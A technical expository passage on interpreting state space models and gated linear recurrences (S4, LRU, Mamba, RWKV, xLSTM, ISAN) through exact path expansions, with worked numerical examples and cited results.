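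There is no QK circuit, because nothing in the input affects where the layer reads. This makes the model weaker than a one-layer transformer. It cannot represent the skip-trigram "keep … in mind". The effects of different tokens on a logit add, so "keep" raises the logit of "mind" by the same amount whether or not the present token is "in".

Even normalisation need not prevent exact expansion. Orvieto and colleagues use batch normalisation, which applies a fixed mean and variance at inference and so folds completely into the neighbouring weights. Elhage and colleagues suggested trying it in transformers for this reason.

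The models differ in the structure of their OV matrices. An S4 layer runs a separate one-channel system on each channel, and S4D keeps this structure, as *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (2024) notes. Each $K_k$ is then diagonal, so each channel depends only on its own past, and a later linear map mixes the channels. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) replaced the separate systems with a single system with many inputs and outputs. Its $K_k$, like the LRU's, is a dense matrix of rank at most $N$, the size of the state. Long-convolution layers have no recurrence and generate the kernel directly, for example with a small network. The shift identity holds for them too, but they have no $A$ to analyse.

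### One head per eigenvalue

A long text has thousands of offsets, but their OV matrices all come from the same three matrices. If $A$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_N$, then

$$C A^k B = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n^k\, c_n b_n^\top ,$$

where $c_n$ is the $n$-th column of $C$ and $b_n^\top$ is the $n$-th row of $B$. Collecting the terms by $n$ instead of by $k$ gives

$$y = \Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} P_n \otimes c_n b_n^\top\Big)\, u, \qquad (P_n)_{ij} = \lambda_n^{\,i-j} \ \text{ for } j \le i .$$

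Each entry of the state, called a mode, now acts as a head with an OV matrix of rank one. Its pattern consists of the powers of one eigenvalue, which, unlike attention weights, do not sum to one. For $\lambda = 0.9$ the sum approaches 10, and it grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The LRU counters this by scaling each mode's input by a learned factor that starts at $\sqrt{1-|\lambda|^2}$.

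For example, a single channel might have two modes, $\lambda_1 = 0.9$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$. Both modes write with weight $1$, and the layer reads them with weights $1$ and $-1$ respectively, so the kernel is $0.9^k - 0.5^k$.

| Offset $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mode | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.349 |
| Second mode | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.062 | −0.031 | −0.001 |
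| Kernel | 0 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.604 | 0.594 | 0.559 | 0.348 |

Each mode alone gives the most weight to the present token, but their combined kernel gives it zero weight and gives the most weight to the token three back. Suppose the contents at four successive tokens are 2, 0, 1 and 0. After the fourth, the first mode holds $0.729 \cdot 2 + 0.9 \cdot 1 = 2.358$ and the second holds $0.125 \cdot 2 + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.75$, so the output is 1.608. The kernel attributes 1.208 of this to the first token and 0.4 to the third.

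Eigenvalues can also be complex, and in a real-valued layer they come in conjugate pairs. Write $\lambda = r e^{i\theta}$ and split the OV matrix into real and imaginary parts, $c\,b^\top = M + iN$. The pair then contributes

$$2 r^k \big(\cos(k\theta)\, M - \sin(k\theta)\, N\big)$$

at offset $k$, which amounts to two real heads whose patterns oscillate as they decay. One of S4D's initialisations sets the continuous-time eigenvalues to $-\tfrac12 + i\pi n$. With a step size of 0.01 (a learned constant in these models, not a gate), a contribution halves about every 139 tokens. The mode with $n=1$ completes a cycle every 200 tokens, and the mode with $n=10$ every 20. The patterns depend on the eigenvalues after the step size has entered, and *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) stresses how strongly the step size affects them.

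The oscillating heads matter for some kinds of data. Gu and colleagues (2022) also tried the real values $-1, -2, -3, \ldots$, which produce decay without oscillation. Accuracy was 5.45 points lower than with one of their complex initialisations on images presented pixel by pixel, and 10.17 points lower on spoken words. Mamba nevertheless starts from these real values, and Gu and Dao suggest that complex numbers help with continuous signals such as audio but not with text.

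### What the weights do not determine

For any invertible matrix $V$, we can replace $(A, B, C)$ with $(V^{-1}AV,\ V^{-1}B,\ CV)$. The kernel stays the same, because each $V$ cancels against a neighbouring $V^{-1}$:

$$CV\,(V^{-1}AV)^k\,V^{-1}B = C A^k B .$$

Gu and colleagues (2021) use this fact to find a form of $A$ that is fast to compute with. The same fact also means that a single entry of the state has no meaning by itself, like a single coordinate of the residual stream or of a value vector.

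The two-mode example shows how misleading the raw weights can be. Let $p$ be the first mode minus the second, and let $q$ be the second. The same layer is then

$$q_t = 0.5\, q_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad p_t = 0.9\, p_{t-1} + 0.4\, q_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = p_t .$$

In the first form, two independent memories both receive the input, and the layer subtracts one from the other. In the second form, the input enters one memory, which feeds another, and the layer reads only the latter. Someone reading the matrices would describe two different mechanisms, but both forms have the same kernel and so give the same output for every input. We should therefore interpret the kernel rather than the matrices.

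A diagonal $A$ removes most of this freedom. If the eigenvalues are all different, we can still reorder the modes, or multiply any $b_n$ by a nonzero number and divide $c_n$ by the same number. Neither changes a mode's $\lambda_n$ or the product $c_n b_n^\top$, so the decomposition into heads is unique for every mode that contributes to the kernel. If several modes share an eigenvalue, the kernel determines only the sum of their OV matrices.

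In a one-channel system, the write and read weights are redundant because only their product affects the output. DSS, a predecessor of S4D, trains that product directly. Gu and colleagues (2022) found a small but consistent gain from training the two weights separately. In one comparison, accuracy on sequential images rose from 84.78% to 85.37%. The extra parameters help optimisation but do not expand the set of functions the layer can represent.

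Almost every matrix is diagonalisable over the complex numbers, so this canonical form is nearly always available in principle, but it can be useless in practice. The matrix that diagonalises S4's initial transition matrix has entries as large as $2^{4N/3}$, or about $5 \times 10^{25}$ for $N = 64$. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic cannot handle modes of that size that nearly cancel, so S4 uses a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank correction instead. An analyst can still compute the kernel of such a layer and work with that.

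### Stacking linear layers adds nothing new

Composition is simpler here than in attention. For two terms from successive layers, with OV matrices $M_2$ and $M_1$,

$$(S_a \otimes M_2)(S_b \otimes M_1) = S_{a+b} \otimes M_2 M_1 ,$$

so the offsets add and the matrices multiply. A compact way to keep track of this is the transfer function, in which a symbol $z$ stands for a delay of one token:

$$G(z) = \sum_k K_k z^k = C\,(I - zA)^{-1} B .$$

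Two stacked layers with residual connections then give

$$(I + G_2)(I + G_1) = I + G_1 + G_2 + G_2 G_1 .$$

This is a path expansion with a direct path, two single-layer terms and a V-composition term. In a transformer, V-composition creates virtual heads with new attention patterns. In a time-invariant recurrence, every composed path is a shift by a fixed offset, and all paths with the same total offset merge into one matrix. Q- and K-composition cannot occur, because no pattern depends on the input. A stack of any depth therefore equals a single time-invariant layer whose state is as large as all the original states combined.

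The example layer's transfer function can be written in two ways:

$$\frac{1}{1-0.9z} - \frac{1}{1-0.5z} = \frac{0.4z}{(1-0.5z)(1-0.9z)} .$$

The left side describes one layer with two modes, and the right side describes two stacked layers with one mode each, joined by a delay and a weight of 0.4. Even the number of layers in a purely linear model therefore depends on how we choose to write the model.

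Anything a deep model gains from its depth must therefore come from the nonlinear functions between its recurrent layers. Orvieto and colleagues point out that a linear time-invariant layer, given a sine wave, can only return a scaled and shifted sine wave of the same frequency. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, spreads the signal to higher frequencies, which the next linear layer can then reshape. They also argue that a linear recurrence can represent any sufficiently regular nonlinear dynamical system once a suitable nonlinear function has re-encoded its inputs, but their argument is conceptual and gives no quantitative bounds.

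Their experiments suggest that these interleaved functions are enough, at least on the benchmark they used. In a six-layer model, replacing a tanh recurrence with a linear one raised accuracy from 43.9% to 50.4% on ListOps, which tests evaluating nested list operations, and from 69.9% to 72.2% on sequential images. So the part of the model that moves information between tokens can be completely linear without reducing accuracy on these tasks.

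The nonlinear functions also stop exact expansion in real S4 models. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) describes a deep S4 network in which each layer applies a pointwise nonlinearity directly after the state space model, followed by a linear map. The LRU has a gated linear unit in the same place, which multiplies one linear function of its input by a sigmoid of another. Even a one-layer model of either kind therefore has no exact token-to-logit tables for its recurrent paths. As in a transformer with MLPs, the expansion is exact only between nonlinearities.

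Within those stretches, the weights form a convolutional network with very long filters. Convolutional networks are familiar in interpretability research, and Elhage and colleagues say that earlier work on vision models was much easier because the weights were organised by relative position. Gu and colleagues (2021) plotted the filters of an S4 model trained on Path-X, a task in which the model must decide whether a path connects two markers in a 128 × 128 image flattened into a sequence. Filters in the first layer covered a few nearby rows of the image, while those in the last layer spanned all of it, at various spatial frequencies. The plots show which parts of the image each filter covers, but not how the model decides whether the markers are connected.

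### The price of fixed routing

*State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II*, a blog post on the theory of Mamba-2, derives the weight from token $j$ to token $i$ in a gated layer as $C_i A_i \cdots A_{j+1} B_j$. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the same at every token, this reduces to $CA^{i-j}B$, which depends only on the distance between the tokens. A time-invariant layer therefore cannot skip filler words or keep a name for as long as it is relevant. It also carries content across document boundaries when training packs several documents into one sequence, whereas a gated layer can clear its state at each boundary.

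Gu and Dao argued for input-dependent gates using two synthetic tasks, the first of which was selective copying. A kernel with its weight at the right offset can copy tokens after a constant delay, but no single kernel works when the distances vary at random. The full comparison combines three kinds of block with three kinds of inner layer. An H3 block has multiplicative gates, like a Mamba block, and Hyena is a long convolution.

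| Block | S4 (time-invariant) | Hyena (time-invariant) | S6 (input-dependent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 18.3% | not reported | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 30.1% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 28.4% | 99.8% |

No block lifts a time-invariant layer above 57%.

For the second task, induction, Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 16, then tested them on lengths from 64 to about a million. Mamba was perfect at every length, and no other model stayed accurate beyond twice the training length. This is weaker evidence against fixed routing, because the models that failed to extrapolate included transformers, whose routing depends on content.

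Fixed routing also hurts ordinary language modelling less than these tasks might suggest. Gu and colleagues (2021) replaced the attention layers of a transformer with S4 and reached a perplexity of 20.95 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, compared with 20.51 for the original. The nonlinear functions between layers evidently make up for much of what the recurrence cannot do, but those computations then happen in the part of the model that does not expand.

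## Fixing the gates to get a linear expansion

A gated layer moves information differently in every text, so no single kernel describes it. But on any one text its gates take definite values, and if we record those values and hold them constant, the layer becomes as linear as a time-invariant one. This is the recurrent counterpart of freezing attention patterns, and it needs no approximation.

### Unrolling the recurrence

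Starting from an empty state, the first three updates of the common template give

$$h_1 = B_1u_1, \qquad h_2 = A_2B_1u_1 + B_2u_2, \qquad h_3 = A_3A_2B_1u_1 + A_3B_2u_2 + B_3u_3 .$$

In a time-invariant layer the products of transitions would be powers of one matrix. Here each token supplies its own factor. Reading the state with $C_t$ gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s\, u_s ,$$

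where the present token, $s=t$, has no transitions and gets the weight $C_tB_t$. The formula holds for any layer that fits the template, even if its transitions are full matrices, provided that the factors stay in order. (In RWKV-6 the product stops at $A_{t-1}$, and the bonus sets the present token's weight.)

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived this sum for Mamba-1 and read its coefficients as an attention matrix. Mamba-1's transitions are diagonal, so the entries of the state never mix, and the weight from token $s$ to token $t$ in one channel is

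$$P_{ts} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} C_t[n]\;\exp\!\Big(a_n\!\!\sum_{m=s+1}^{t}\!\!\Delta_m\Big)\;\Delta_s B_s[n] .$$

The last factor is how strongly token $s$ writes to entry $n$, the exponential is the fraction of that write left at token $t$, and $C_t[n]$ is how strongly token $t$ reads the entry. If the step sizes after token $s$ add up to 0.7, an entry with $a_n=-1$ keeps about 50% of what the token wrote, and an entry with $a_n=-2$ keeps about 25%. Because $B_s$ and $C_t$ can have either sign, the weights $P_{ts}$ can be positive or negative, and they need not sum to one.

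The exponential is the only factor that involves the tokens in between. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) removes it, along with the step size, by analysing a simplified model in which every decay equals 1. The weight is then $\sum_n C_t[n]B_s[n]$, which depends only on the two ends of the path. This makes the analysis easier but changes the model, whereas fixing the gates leaves the model's output on the recorded text unchanged.

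### From the recurrence to the whole block

The unrolled sum is linear in the content $u_s$ once $A$, $B$ and $C$ are fixed, but in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 the content is a nonlinear function of the residual stream. The input projection and the short convolution are already linear. For the SiLU after them, we record the sigmoid $\sigma(p)$ of its input $p$ for each channel and token and treat it as one more gate.

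Suppose the convolution adds 3 from one token and $-3$ from the next. Their sum is 0, so the SiLU returns 0. With the sigmoid fixed at $\sigma(0)=0.5$, the two tokens contribute 1.5 and $-1.5$, which correctly sum to 0. Applying the SiLU to each part separately would give about 2.86 and $-0.14$, which sum to 2.72.

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, chose the second method. They argue that the SiLU prevents an exact sum over tokens because it is not additive, and they found that applying it to each part gave smaller errors than Taylor expansions around zero. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, they report an error of 0.21 in the first 16 layers and 0.57 in the last 16. Continuing to train the model without the activation brought the error to zero and hardly changed translation quality (83.3 against 83.4 on COMET, an automatic score). But an exact sum doesn't require retraining.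 Their decomposition already treats the step sizes, the output gate and the scale of Mamba-2's normalisation as known numbers, and it could treat the SiLU's sigmoid the same way. However, a token's contribution would then depend on a sigmoid that its neighbours in the convolution also influence.

Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, do fix the sigmoid. They write each channel of the block as a product of matrices that act across positions. In the present notation,

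$$G = \text{diag}(g)\;P\;\text{diag}(\sigma)\;F .$$

From right to left, $F$ holds shifted copies of the convolution filter, $\text{diag}(\sigma)$ the recorded sigmoids, $P$ the weights of the recurrence, and $\text{diag}(g)$ the output gate. Implementations also add a learned multiple of the current content, $D u_t$, to the output of the recurrence, which changes $P$ only by adding $D$ to its diagonal.

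Normalisation also becomes linear if we record the divisor and hold it fixed, because the division is its only nonlinear step. For Mamba-2's normalisation after the output gate, Zimerman and colleagues put the recorded divisors into another diagonal matrix on the left of the product. The normalisation before each block adds a diagonal matrix on the right.

For one Mamba-1 block, we therefore need to record three numbers per channel at each token (the step size, the sigmoid and the output gate), plus the shared vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$ and one divisor for the incoming normalisation. Learned biases remain as constants, so the map is, strictly speaking, affine. These biases act like paths that start inside the model rather than at a token.

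For the other layers, we record and fix different values. In RWKV-6, the token shift becomes linear once we fix its mixing proportions. In the mLSTM, as Pöppel and colleagues define it, we fix the input, forget and output gates and the denominator $\max(|n_t^\top q_t|, 1)$. Since $n_t$ is a weighted sum of all the keys so far, every earlier token influences that denominator, and fixing it hides this influence. Zimerman and colleagues also apply the method outside these three families, to Griffin, whose recurrence is a gated version of the LRU.

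### What counts as a gate is partly a choice

The linear expansion is not unique because we can choose how much of the output gate to fix. In Mamba this gate is $\text{SiLU}(z_t) = z_t\,\sigma(z_t)$, where $z_t$ is linear in the residual stream. If we fix only the sigmoid, the gate carries content too, and the block's output is a product of two signals that are both linear in the stream.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *MambaLRP* when they adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among its inputs by passing shares back through the layers. They require the shares to add up to the output. For the SiLU and the recurrence, they achieve this by holding $\sigma(p)$, $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant. For the output gate, multiplying each input by its gradient counts the product twice, once for each factor, so they halve the result.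 Suppose the recurrence produces 3 and the gate is 2, giving a product of 6. Fixing the gate credits all 6 to the tokens whose content the recurrence carried. Halving credits 3 to those tokens and 3 to the current token, whose stream vector produced the gate.

Both accounts add up to 6. In an ablation, the halved version gave better explanations than fixing one factor, but that result concerns attributing predictions to input words. Fixing the whole gate suits a path expansion because it keeps every path linear. The same choice arises within the recurrence, because $B_s$ and $C_t$ in Mamba-1 are also linear functions of the post-SiLU content. Calling $u_s$ the content and $B_s$ a gate follows the analogy with attention, in which values are carried and keys are only matched, but the algebra allows other choices.

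Exactness on one text is also easy to get. For any function $f$ and any nonzero input $x$, the matrix $f(x)x^\top/(x^\top x)$ maps $x$ to $f(x)$. Freezing chosen parts of the network is more structured, but it too works outside recurrent models. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) fixed the softmax patterns, the nonlinear factors of the gated MLPs and the normalisation divisors in Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and other transformers. This gave one matrix per input token, which together reproduced the final embedding with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. However, Golden has to recompute the matrices for every text, and a path expansion is useful only if most of it stays the same from one text to the next.

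### The counterpart of the OV circuit

In a Mamba block, the part that stays the same is the pair of projections at either end. Zimerman and colleagues leave them out because they do not mix tokens, but they determine what the block moves. Let $i_c^\top$ be the row of the input projection that feeds channel $c$, and let $o_c$ be the column of the output projection that the channel writes through. With fixed gates, the block computes

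$$\text{output} = \Big(\sum_c G^c \otimes o_c i_c^\top\Big)\, x .$$

This has the same form as the formula for attention heads. $G^c$ corresponds to the attention pattern, which changes with the text, and $o_c i_c^\top$ corresponds to $W_{OV}$, which stays the same for every text. Each channel of Mamba-1 is thus a head with a rank-one OV matrix, so a block with 4,096 channels has 4,096 such heads.

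In a one-layer model, the token-to-logit table of a channel is $(W_Uo_c)(i_c^\top W_E)$, the product of two lists with one entry per vocabulary item. One list gives how strongly each token feeds the channel, and the other gives how much the channel raises or lowers each logit. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the two lists contain 100,000 numbers, while the full table has 2.5 billion. An analyst could sort both lists and read the top entries, but these might not make sense, since a single channel need not correspond to anything meaningful.

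Since the channels of a Mamba-2 head share the weights $P_{ts}$, the head moves a whole vector at once, the value vector in the notation of *StateX* (2025), a paper on enlarging the states of trained recurrent models. The rank of the head's map can be as high as the head size. If we leave out the convolution and the normalisation, the map from token $s$ to token $t$ is

$$P_{ts}\; W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}(g_t)\,\text{diag}(\sigma_s)\,W_x ,$$

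where both projections are restricted to the head's channels. The two diagonal matrices are a difference from attention. A transformer head has the same OV matrix in every text, but a Mamba-2 head has a weighted sum of 64 or 128 fixed rank-one maps, and the weights depend on both tokens. The shared routing is therefore as simple as in attention, while what the head moves is not quite constant. Mamba-3 has no SiLU on the content, so only $g_t$ remains, and the mLSTM's output gate has the same effect.

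### Two layers, and how many paths

A model made only of Mamba blocks has no separate MLP layers, so with all its gates and divisors fixed, the expansion runs from tokens to logits without interruption. With two layers, and leaving out the diagonal factors from normalisation, it is

$$\begin{aligned} T = {}& \text{Id}\otimes W_UW_E \;+\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{2}\sum_c G^{\ell,c}\otimes \big(W_U\,o_{\ell,c}\,i_{\ell,c}^\top W_E\big) \\ &+\; \sum_{c,d} G^{2,d}G^{1,c}\otimes \big(i_{2,d}^\top o_{1,c}\big)\big(W_U\,o_{2,d}\,i_{1,c}^\top W_E\big). \end{aligned}$$

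The last sum corresponds to the virtual attention heads of a transformer. Because every map has rank one, the connection between two channels is a single number, $i_{2,d}^\top o_{1,c}$, which measures how strongly channel $d$ reads what channel $c$ writes. An analyst can compute all these numbers from the weights and put them in one table.

The table is large, though. With 4,096 channels per layer, a two-layer model has one direct path, 8,192 paths through one channel and about 16.8 million through two. Counting Mamba-2's heads instead, at 64 per layer, gives 1, 128 and 4,096. Each two-layer path also sums over intermediate positions. Even without the convolution, content from token 3 can reach token 10 by eight routes, since the first layer can carry it to any position from 3 to 10 and the second can carry it the rest of the way. Deeper models have too many paths to list. Pitorro and Treviso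 mention a Mamba model with 370 million parameters, 48 layers and a stream of 1,024 dimensions. At the usual expansion factor of two, it has 2,048 channels per layer and so $2{,}049^{48}$ paths, or roughly $10^{159}$.

To find out which path lengths matter, one can adapt the method that Elhage and colleagues used for attention-only transformers, which runs the model repeatedly with frozen attention patterns. Here one freezes every gate instead, by saving its values and forcing them in later runs. The gates are the step sizes, write and read vectors, SiLU sigmoids, output gates and normalisation divisors, including the divisor of the final normalisation. The rest of the method is the same, except that it counts blocks instead of heads, so each further run adds the paths through one more block.

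A model with $L$ blocks needs $L+2$ runs, so the 48-layer model would need 50. The code has to insert the saved values inside the recurrence, not just at the block's output, so that the gates aren't computed from the altered stream. The procedure follows from the algebra, but no one is known to have made this measurement on Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM. It would also share the original's limitation, because even the shortest paths would benefit from gates set by deeper computation.

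### A recurrent language model with an exact expansion

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a recurrent model for which this kind of expansion covers everything up to the final softmax. The network (ISAN for short) reads text one character at a time. Each character $x$ has its own matrix $W_x$ and its own vector $b_x$, and the state evolves as

$$h_t = W_{x_t}h_{t-1} + b_{x_t} .$$

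A fixed affine map turns the state directly into logits. In the template's terms, the transition and the write depend on the current character, and the read is constant. The gates come from a lookup table, so finding them doesn't require running the model.

The main model used Text8, a collection of Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space. It had 216 state entries and 1,271,619 parameters, 99% of them in the 27 transition matrices. Unrolling the recurrence expresses the logits as a constant plus one vector per past character:

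$$\kappa^t_s = W_{ro}\,\big(W_{x_t}W_{x_{t-1}}\cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\big)\,b_{x_s} ,$$

where $W_{ro}$ is the readout matrix. The learned initial state adds a similar term.

In one example, the model has read "annual reve" and must predict the next letter. The contributions from "reve" and the space before it favour "r", as in "reverse". Adding the contributions from "annual" changes the prediction to "n", as in "revenue". Both totals are exact sums of the vectors $\kappa^t_s$, so the explanation doesn't require estimating which characters mattered.

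Foerster and colleagues also summed the vectors over whole words, and found that "was" and "higher" contributed strongly to predicting the letters of "than". On average, a character's contribution shrank quickly over the first ten or so characters and slowly after that. They suggest that the fast decay reflects information within a word and the slow decay reflects information across words. As they included more history, predictions improved rapidly up to about ten characters and then levelled off.

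The exact expansion cost nothing on Text8 at the largest size. The table gives the loss in bits per character, where lower is better.

| Maximum parameters | ISAN | LSTM | GRU | Plain RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| 320,000 | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| 1.28 million | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The model works because it switches matrices. A network with the same linear form but one matrix for all characters reached only 3.1 bits, whatever its size. This is barely better than the 3.3 bits of a Naive Bayes model, which multiplies separate contributions from the earlier characters. A nonlinear readout improved the unswitched network to 2.15 bits, still far behind the switched model.

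ISAN did worse than an LSTM when there were more possible tokens or the text was more varied. When Foerster and colleagues encoded Text8 as pairs of characters, which gives 729 possible tokens, an ISAN with 1.3 million parameters reached 3.55 bits per pair and an equally large LSTM reached 3.4. On the Billion Word Benchmark, their best ISAN reached 1.36 bits per character with 41 million parameters, compared with 1.1 for an LSTM with 44 million. This is probably partly because each token needs its own matrix, so a larger vocabulary leaves fewer parameters for each matrix. With 216 state entries, a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 2.3 billion parameters for the transitions alone. Mamba and its relatives avoid this by computing their gates from the residual stream.

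Foerster and colleagues completely understood an ISAN they trained on a small task. The network had 35 state entries and tracked the nesting depth of two kinds of bracket, from 0 to 5, reporting it one step late. Because the state passes through no nonlinear function, they could rewrite it in other coordinates, and they used linear regression to find coordinates in which most entries are zero. In these coordinates, the state marks the current and previous depth of each bracket type. The matrix for "[" moves the marker for the current square-bracket depth up one place, stopping at 5, and leaves the round-bracket marker where it is. The output depends on the previous depths. The solution uses 24 dimensions, and the other 11 have no noticeable effect.

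### Value paths and gate paths

An ISAN contribution $\kappa^t_s$ depends on every character after $s$, but not on the characters before it. For example, the contribution of "annual" towards "revenue" is multiplied by the matrices for the space and for "r", "e", "v" and "e". The expansion attributes the whole contribution to "annual", even though different letters in between would have changed it.

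A channel with one state entry shows the problem in its simplest form. Let it write and read with weight 1, and let the contents at three tokens be 2, 0 and 1. The decay is 0.5 at token 2 and 0.9 at token 3. The output at token 3 is then

$$0.9\cdot 0.5\cdot 2 \;+\; 0.9\cdot 0 \;+\; 1 \;=\; 0.9 + 0 + 1 \;=\; 1.9 .$$

Now change the decay at token 2 to 0.1 and leave everything else alone.

| Decay at token 2 | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 | Output |
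|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 | 1 | 1.18 |

Token 2 causes the output to fall by 0.72, although its own contribution is zero in both rows. The whole change appears under token 1, whose content and gates are the same in both rows. This can easily happen in Mamba-1 because a channel's step size depends on all the channels, so a token with no content in one channel can still clear that channel's state.

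A value path is a route that carries an input's content to the output with all gates fixed. Along a gate path, an input affects the output by changing a gate. In the example, token 2 acts only through a gate path. The fixed-gate expansion lists every value path but no gate paths.

The effects of gate paths do not add up, so we cannot complete the list by giving each token one more number. In the example, lowering only the decay at token 3 from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the output by 0.4, and lowering only the decay at token 2 reduces it by 0.72. Lowering both reduces it by 0.8, which is less than the sum of the separate reductions (1.12), because the two decays multiply.

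Leaving out the gate path can reverse the sign of an effect even within a single SiLU. At $p=-3$, where the recorded sigmoid is 0.047, the fixed-gate map, which keeps only the value path, gives the correct output but implies that raising $p$ slightly will raise it. The output actually falls, with a slope of about $-0.088$, because the sigmoid also grows with $p$ and multiplies a negative number.

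Golden found the same trade-off in whole transformers. The map with frozen nonlinear terms reproduced the output but failed for nearby inputs. The ordinary Jacobian, computed with nothing frozen, approximates the effect of small changes but did not reproduce the output when multiplied by the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write out the difference for Mamba. When the gates are not frozen, multiplying each input by its gradient produces an extra term from the dependence of $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ on the input, so the inputs' contributions no longer add up to the output. They treat this term as an error and remove it to restore the sum, but it is also the first-order effect of the gate paths.

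Running a model on an altered text can separate the effects that pass through value paths from those that pass through gates. The first run uses the new tokens with the old gates, which gives the change through value paths. The second run lets the gates update as well, which gives the rest of the change, including any interaction between the two. In the three-token example, the first run changes nothing and the second accounts for the whole drop of 0.72. This method handles only one alteration at a time and gives no general formula for the gate paths, of which there are a great many. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the decay of one state entry at token 500 is a factor in 249,999 weights, one for each pair of an earlier token and a position from 500 onwards.

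## What decides which past tokens are read

In an attention head, the QK circuit scores pairs of tokens, and the softmax of those scores sets how strongly the present token reads each earlier one. A gated recurrent layer has no such step, and part of the past has already faded from its state when the present token arrives. When the transitions are diagonal, though, the weight from token $s$ to token $t$ splits into factors that we can study separately, and one of them closely resembles the QK circuit. (The full-matrix transitions of RWKV-7 do not split this way.)

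### Three factors

Mamba-2 is the simplest case, because each head multiplies its whole state by a single number. A number can move past any vector or matrix in a product, and *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* uses this to pull the decays out from between $C_t$ and $B_s$. With the step size written separately, the weight is

$$P_{ts} = \underbrace{C_t B_s}_{\text{match}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\Delta_s}_{\text{write strength}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\exp\Big(a\sum_{m=s+1}^{t}\Delta_m\Big)}_{\text{retention}} .$$

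The match depends on both ends of the path, and the write strength depends only on the source. The retention is the fraction of the write left at token $t$. It depends on every token after the source, up to and including $t$, but not on what the source wrote or what token $t$ reads.

The mLSTM's weight has the same three factors before normalisation. Pöppel and colleagues derive a parallel form in which this weight is $(q_t^\top k_s)\, i_s \prod_{m=s+1}^{t} f_m$. RWKV-6 has no separate write strength, so only the length of the key can make one token's write stronger than another's.

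The third factor changes what a head can express. An attention head that implements the skip-trigram "keep … in mind" allows any tokens between "keep" and "in". Those tokens can reduce the attention on "keep", but only to the extent that they also match "in". In a Mamba-2 head, each token in between multiplies the weight of "keep" by its own decay, regardless of the current token.

### The match has a table over the vocabulary

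Beck and colleagues define the mLSTM's queries and keys as linear functions of the layer's input plus a bias. Leaving out the biases, the match is

$$q_t^\top k_s = x_t^\top W_q^\top W_k\, x_s ,$$

which has exactly the form of an attention score. In a one-layer model, the normalised stream at a token depends only on which token it is. Putting the normalised embeddings in place of $x_t$ and $x_s$ therefore gives a table with one entry for every pair of vocabulary items. As with a QK circuit, the rank of this table is small, at most the dimension of the keys plus whatever the biases add.

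In Mamba-2, the match is not bilinear in the residual stream, because a SiLU acts on $B_t$ and $C_t$. If we leave out the short convolution, each vocabulary item still has one read vector and one write vector, so we can make a table of the dot products between them. All heads share $B_t$ and $C_t$ by default, so the whole layer needs only one table.

Mamba-3 gives each head some freedom here. The constants that Lahoti and colleagues add to $B_t$ and $C_t$ differ from head to head. If we call them $b$ and $c$ and ignore the rotations for now, a head's match is

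$$(C_t + c)(B_s + b) = C_tB_s + C_t b + c B_s + c\,b .$$

The first term is the shared table, the second and third are lists with one entry per vocabulary token, and the last is a single number. A head with a large $cB_s$ for some source token reads that token strongly whatever the present token is. A variant of Mamba-3 with several inputs and outputs per channel has more tables. At rank 4, it has four read vectors and four write vectors per token, which gives 16 matches for each pair of tokens but only one decay.

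The convolution makes the tables much larger because the vectors at each end of the path then depend on several tokens. For instance, the original xLSTM block applies a convolution over four tokens before computing queries and keys, but not before computing values. Such a head therefore moves information from one token, but the match between query and key depends on up to eight.

### The log of the retention is a sum

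The retention depends on the whole stretch of text between source and reader, so no table indexed by pairs of tokens can hold it. Taking the logarithm solves most of this problem:

$$\log(\text{retention}) = \sum_{m=s+1}^{t} a\,\Delta_m .$$

Each token contributes one term, and the terms do not interact. In a one-layer model, $\Delta_m$ depends only on which token is at position $m$, so we can compute $a\Delta$ from the weights for every vocabulary item and store the results as a table of log-decays. To find how much of a source survives, we add the entries for the later tokens.

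Take a head with $a=-1$, a step size of 0.1 for ordinary tokens and a step size of 3 for a full stop.

| Tokens after the source | Sum of step sizes | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| four ordinary tokens | 0.4 | $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$ |
| three ordinary tokens and a full stop | 3.3 | $e^{-3.3} = 0.04$ |

The full stop has the same effect in any of the four positions. An analyst who found such a list could tell, without running the model, that this head forgets at the end of a sentence and otherwise loses half of its stored information roughly every seven tokens.

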